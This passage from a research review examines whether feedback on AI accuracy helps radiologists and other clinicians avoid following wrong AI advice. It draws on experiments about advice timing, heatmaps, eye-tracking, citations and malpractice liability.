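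Researchers could feasibly measure this by recording radiologists' unaided and final answers, giving feedback to a random half of them, and repeating the measurement on new cases several months later. Suppose RAIR was 27% without feedback, as in the prostate MRI experiment, and feedback raised it to 37%. For an 80% chance of detecting that increase, each group would need about 340 cases in which the radiologist was wrong at first and the AI was right. If such cases were as common as in that experiment, this would take about 25 radiologists per group, each reading 75 scans. The actual numbers would be higher, because readings by the same radiologist or of the same scan aren't independent.

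#### Transfer to new cases

Most of the experiments used new cases after the feedback, but these were usually of the same kind as the earlier ones. In Liu's reanalysis, the tutorial that He and colleagues tested made no detectable difference, even a few minutes later, to how many participants correctly answered new questions where the AI was wrong (−1.4 percentage points, interval −8.9 to +6.0).

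People can also transfer what they learn about an AI to tasks where it doesn't apply. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the assistant's record on four questions affected how people treated its advice on a fifth, which could be about another subject. A general language model that is good at physics may well be good at probability too, but a radiologist who learns that an AI is reliable for large lung nodules has little reason to trust it more on small ones. Some of the online workers whom Mozannar and colleagues taught with examples overgeneralized similarly.

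#### When the AI's quality changes

The best evidence on how people adjust when an AI changes comes from a chess experiment by Chong and colleagues, which Liu reanalysed. In it, 100 people chose moves with an AI's advice. For some participants, the AI was right on 80% of the first 20 problems but only 20% of the last ten. Developers wouldn't knowingly release an update this bad, but the experiment shows how quickly people respond to a large drop in accuracy.

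| Problems | AI's accuracy | Participants' final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 20 | 80% | 69.6% |
| 21 to 25 | 20% | 20.8% |
| 26 to 30 | 20% | 32.8% |

Right after the change, participants scored about what they would have scored by accepting every suggestion. Their unaided choices showed no comparable drop, so the problems hadn't become harder. Their scores recovered by 12 points over the next few problems (interval 5 to 19), which suggests they had begun to notice the change. But of the 48 participants who had done well enough before the change for Liu to calculate a recovery, only four got back to 90% of their earlier score.

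A clinician would find a real update much harder to notice. If an AI's accuracy fell from 90% to 85%, someone would need nearly 700 cases with known answers from before the update, and as many from after it, to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. A hospital can find out sooner from its stored scans, but a radiologist who sees four disagreements a year would have to rely on the hospital to tell her. Until it did, she would at best remember what she had learned about the old version.

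## Influences on reliance that feedback leaves in place

A clinician may remember everything she learned from feedback and still not act on it, because her decision also depends on when the AI's advice appears, where the AI's marks direct her attention, how convincing the advice looks, and whether someone could later blame her for rejecting it. Experiments show fairly clearly that wrong advice leads clinicians to give up correct answers. But few of these experiments included information for participants about the AI's accuracy, so we don't know how much feedback would help.

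A clinician can recognize the right answer without acting on it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation, radiology residents gave each case a BI-RADS score and separately chose what to do next for the patient. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong but the residents gave the right score, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI in 19.4% of cases. The opposite mismatch, a wrong score with the right management, occurred in 4.3% of evaluations (p = 0.003). Some residents may have acted out of caution rather than deference, especially if the AI's estimate was too high. Clinicians who judge the AI correctly could likewise still make the wrong decision.

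### Advice before or after the first reading

An experiment at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan gives little support to the idea that withholding the AI's advice until radiologists have made an unaided reading protects their judgement. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI, then with AI and heatmaps, with at least a month between sessions. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. The radiologists saw half of this altered advice before deciding and half after a first reading.

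| Altered advice | Followed without heatmap | Followed with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Shown before the radiologist's decision | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Shown after a first reading | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

Without heatmaps, the two orders differ by only four readings, which could easily be chance. The counts also aren't fully comparable, because a mistake counted when the advice came second only if the radiologist switched from a right answer to a wrong one, while some of the wrong answers when it came first may have been ones the radiologist would have given anyway. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the order matters, but it does show that making a first reading gives little protection against wrong advice. RSR was at most 66% when the advice came second, compared with 89% among the radiologists in the prostate MRI experiment.

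Filippo Pesapane, who led the Milan research, still advises radiologists to read images before seeing the AI's output. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, he calls this "the cheapest available protection against anchoring on someone else's answer". Fogliato and colleagues' experiment with veterinary radiologists is better evidence for this practice, although reading first also made the radiologists less likely to accept correct AI advice.

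The heatmaps cut both rates by about half, which looks like a much bigger benefit than feedback has achieved, but heatmaps may help less in practice. They always came in the third session, after the radiologists had read the same mammograms twice. The researchers had also altered the AI's recommendations but apparently not the heatmaps, so the two may have visibly disagreed. When a real AI makes a mistake, its heatmap comes from the same faulty analysis and may look consistent with the mistake. Pesapane himself warns that a heatmap can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

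The size of the effect is uncertain too. Based on the raw counts, the odds of following wrong advice were about 0.4 times as high with heatmaps as without them, in both orders. The researchers' adjusted figures are 0.56 and 0.61, and AuntMinnieEurope doesn't explain the difference.

Experience helped only partly. The two least experienced radiologists followed 41.7% of the altered advice that they saw first, and the two most experienced followed 30.0%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a larger experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the supposed AI credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists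 rated 45.5% correctly and inexperienced ones only 19.8%.

### Where the radiologist looks

A radiologist has to notice a cancer before overruling an AI that missed it. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British breast screening programme. The readers interpreted 60 mammograms without AI and the same 60 with it six weeks later. The set included unusually many AI mistakes, with 14 missed cancers and 14 false alarms.

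On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. A typical reader therefore found about ten of them alone, but only five or six with the AI. Every reader did the unaided round first, so the experiment can't separate the AI's effect from that of rereading, but rereading alone is unlikely to cause such a large drop.

An older experiment by Alberdi and colleagues found a similar gap with computer-aided detection, an earlier kind of software that marks suspicious spots. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) report in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* that in this experiment, readers working without the software identified 46% of the cancers it had missed, while a separate group using it identified 21%.

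The AI's false alarms had the opposite effect in the eye-tracking study. On those 14 mammograms, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39% even though the AI was wrong. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one example, a normal mammogram on which the AI had marked three spots with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it without AI, but only two did with AI. The low scores may have reassured them, although the software displayed a mark for anything that scored 10% or more. A reader who finds unmarked areas and low scores reassuring will raise fewer false alarms and miss more cancers, which fits both results.

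Eye movements changed much less than accuracy did. On the cancers that the AI had missed, readers fixed their gaze on a spot 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without it. The average fixation also shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds in one group of cases. Taib and colleagues identify these in their abstract as the AI's false alarms, while AuntMinnie reports that they were the missed cancers. Pesapane writes that the eye-tracking explained the mechanism, but such small differences in averages can't show whether readers never looked at the cancers or looked and dismissed them.

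A description of what the AI misses helps a reader only with cancers she has noticed. If she never looks at them, she needs a search habit instead, such as examining the whole image before switching on the AI's marks.

The AI's effect on attention can also be useful. In a study by Jessie Gommers and colleagues, 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. With AI, they detected cancer more accurately and spent more time looking at regions with real lesions, according to RSNA. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that they also spent less time on the rest of the breast. This saves effort when the AI has marked the right place but is risky when it hasn't. Feedback that raises radiologists' opinion of the AI could therefore make them search unmarked areas less carefully, though neither experiment tested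 this.

### Evidence that looks convincing

AI advice often comes with something that makes it look well founded, such as a citation. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who thought that a citation supported the language model's answer followed the answer much more often, whether it was right or wrong. The citations were some guide to accuracy, since the model was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question judged at least one citation supportive, and 65.8% of the time otherwise.

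The published counts also show how useful the citations were when a physician and the model disagreed and one of them was right.

| Physician's view of the citations | Model right | Physician switched when the model was right | Physician switched when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the answer | 121 of 144 (84%) | 77% | 65% |
| None did | 50 of 75 (67%) | 34% | 8% |

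Even without a supportive citation, the model was right in two-thirds of these disagreements. A feedback page with this table would therefore give physicians a reason to follow the model in every case. Doing so would have raised their accuracy from 82.6% to the model's 87.5% (calculated from the counts), but they would have given up all 48 of the right answers they had when the model was wrong, including the 31 they actually kept.

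To keep those answers and still benefit from the model, physicians would have to distinguish a source that proves the answer from one that only discusses the same disease or drug. Chanda and colleagues found that physicians didn't do this reliably. The researchers suggest that the software could flag weak evidence or require an explicit check before a physician changes her answer. Both would happen while she is deciding, when she may not be thinking about a report on last month's accuracy.

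The experiment can't show whether feedback would have weakened the influence of citations, because the physicians never learned whether the advice was right. The researchers highlighted relevant sentences in each source, which may have made some sources look more convincing. They also hid the names of the textbooks and guidelines, and in practice a respected name could add to a citation's influence. Chanda and colleagues cite another study in which flawed suggestions from a language model made physicians less accurate despite their training in AI.

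### The cost of overruling the AI

A radiologist who overrules the AI and misses a disease it had detected may be sued, with the AI's warning used as evidence against her. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes a 2025 experiment in which mock jurors were more likely to blame a radiologist in this situation. Grayson Baird, who led the research, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you."

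This can stop a change in belief from changing a decision. Let $p$ be the radiologist's estimate of the probability of disease, $F$ the cost of a false alarm and $M$ the cost of a missed disease. Let $L$ be the extra cost to her of missing something that the AI had flagged. She does best for herself by recommending follow-up on a flagged scan when

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M+L}$$

Suppose a missed disease is twice as bad as a false alarm, as Agarwal and colleagues estimated for the typical radiologist. Without the extra cost $L$, she should recommend follow-up when $p$ is above 33%. If $L$ is as large as $M$, the cutoff falls to 20%. Now suppose feedback teaches her that the AI raises many false alarms, so her estimate of $p$ for a flagged scan drops from 40% to 25%. She would stop recommending follow-up if there were no extra cost, but with the cutoff at 20% she still recommends it, even though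 she has learned what the feedback was meant to teach her.

#### How mock jurors judge the radiologist

How a radiologist uses AI affects how much jurors blame her. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports an experiment in which 282 people read about an invented lawsuit. In the case, a patient with signs of a stroke had a brain scan, which the AI correctly flagged as abnormal. The radiologist missed the bleeding, the patient received a blood thinner, and the bleeding caused irreversible brain damage.

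Participants sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result (74 of 140, 52.9%) than when she had read it only afterward (106 of 142, 74.7%; p = 0.0002). AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that the 52.9% figure is close to results for similar cases without AI. Reading twice may therefore remove most of the extra blame for overruling the AI. The experiment changed both the order and the number of readings, so it can't show which of them mattered to participants. It also didn't test cases in which the AI misses the disease.

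Information about the AI's errors can also protect a radiologist. In the 2025 experiment, half of the participants sided with the patient when the radiologist and the AI had both missed a bleed. The share fell to a third when participants learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). The figures a hospital compiles for feedback might therefore also help radiologists in court, at least where they show that the AI often errs.

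Disagreeing with an AI can count against doctors outside American jury trials too. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 2,808 people to judge an invented case in which a cancer patient was harmed after chemotherapy. The sample included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's choice of dose was on a scale from 1 to 7.

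| Average rating | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, which must be a misprint.)

For the same dose, every group rated the doctor as more reasonable when the AI had agreed with her. Four of the six differences were statistically significant before correction for multiple comparisons. But a doctor who rejected the AI's advice to give standard care received about the same rating as one who accepted its nonstandard advice. Pressure to follow the AI is therefore probably strongest when its advice matches ordinary practice. Most scan readings have no equivalent of a standard dose, so it's unclear how well this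 result applies to radiology.

These experiments used short written cases, without lawyers, testimony or discussion among jurors. They also measured what other people think of a doctor, whereas reliance depends on what the doctor expects them to think. Fear of a lawsuit did affect more than half of the breast radiologists in a survey described in *Radiologist burnout*. The programme that Carney and colleagues tested addressed this fear directly but had no detectable effect on recall rates.

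#### Whether the AI's result stays on file

Some hospitals permanently store the AI's findings with the patient's images. Bernstein and colleagues tested whether this affects radiologists' decisions. Five radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions and decided whether each patient needed a CT scan. The researchers invented the AI's results and made 12 of them wrong, labelling four cancers normal and eight normal X-rays abnormal. In one session, they told the radiologists that the hospital would delete the AI's results, and in two others that it would keep them.

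| X-rays on which the AI was wrong | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI results deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI results kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI results kept, suspicious area outlined | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Keeping the AI's results seemed to make radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice, but the advice itself had a much larger effect. Wrong positive results raised the false alarm rate by 29 percentage points even when the radiologists expected the hospital to delete them, and keeping them added 5.5 points (p = 0.03). With five radiologists each reading eight X-rays, those 5.5 points represent about two of 40 readings, far too few to be significant in an ordinary paired test. The increase in missed cancers when results were kept wasn't significant (p = 0.13).

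Radiologists missed fewer cancers when the AI's results included outlines than when the same results came without them (p = 0.04), although the AI outlined nothing on those X-rays. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that outlines on other X-rays may have left radiologists with more energy to search. The session with outlines always came last, so practice could also explain the improvement.

The radiologists faced no real legal risk, so the effect of keeping results could be larger in practice. The experiment is also one of the few in which radiologists received accurate information about an AI before using it. The researchers correctly told them that its AUROC was above 0.85, but the radiologists still followed many of its mistakes.

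### Combining feedback with changes to workflow and accountability

Feedback might work better if a hospital also changed the conditions that work against it. AuntMinnieEurope lists several changes that could make AI support safer, including recording an unaided reading, training clinicians on the AI's common failures and teaching from disagreements. Recording an unaided reading is especially useful because it supplies the data for RAIR and RSR and may reduce blame in court, though it takes extra time. The mock-juror researchers expect this recording to reduce undue reliance on AI too, but only "theoretically", according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*

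Pesapane also recommends that radiologists note every disagreement with the AI, and suggests that after a year the notes will show where it fails in their department. This will work only if there are enough disagreements and someone adds the true diagnoses. Radiologists may also start to overrule the AI less, even when it is wrong, because a patient's lawyer might want to see the notes. A hospital would have to decide who can see them, and check whether the law lets it keep them private.

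Accountability can make radiologists rely on AI less or more. According to RSNA, Dratsch has suggested that radiologists who feel accountable for their decisions will be less inclined to follow an AI uncritically. But if a hospital asks for an explanation only when radiologists overrule the AI, following it becomes the easier choice. Asking them to explain a sample of their agreements as well would remove that difference. General pressure to perform well doesn't seem to be enough to prevent uncritical reliance. Bernstein and colleagues told radiologists that senior colleagues would compare their results, but the radiologists still followed wrong advice.

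No study seems to have tested performance feedback together with changes to workflow or accountability meant to support it. Ewals and colleagues combined two kinds of tutorial with AI output that either did or didn't disclose the AI's reasoning, but they gave radiologists no feedback on their own use of AI advice. Chen and colleagues changed the workflow when they introduced feedback, but in the opposite direction to one that would support it, by showing the AI's prediction from the start. It is therefore plausible but untested that feedback needs such support, and this idea shouldn't be used to excuse every disappointing result.

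A hospital could test whether recording disagreements with the AI changes the effect of feedback by randomly assigning radiologists to receive feedback or not, and separately to have their disagreements kept private or added to the patient's file. To show that feedback raises RAIR by ten points more under one policy than the other, the trial would need about four times as many radiologists as a trial of feedback alone. That means at least 200 radiologists, each reading 75 scans, if disagreements were as common as in the prostate MRI experiment. The trial would also have to use real patients, because radiologists can't be sued over test scans.
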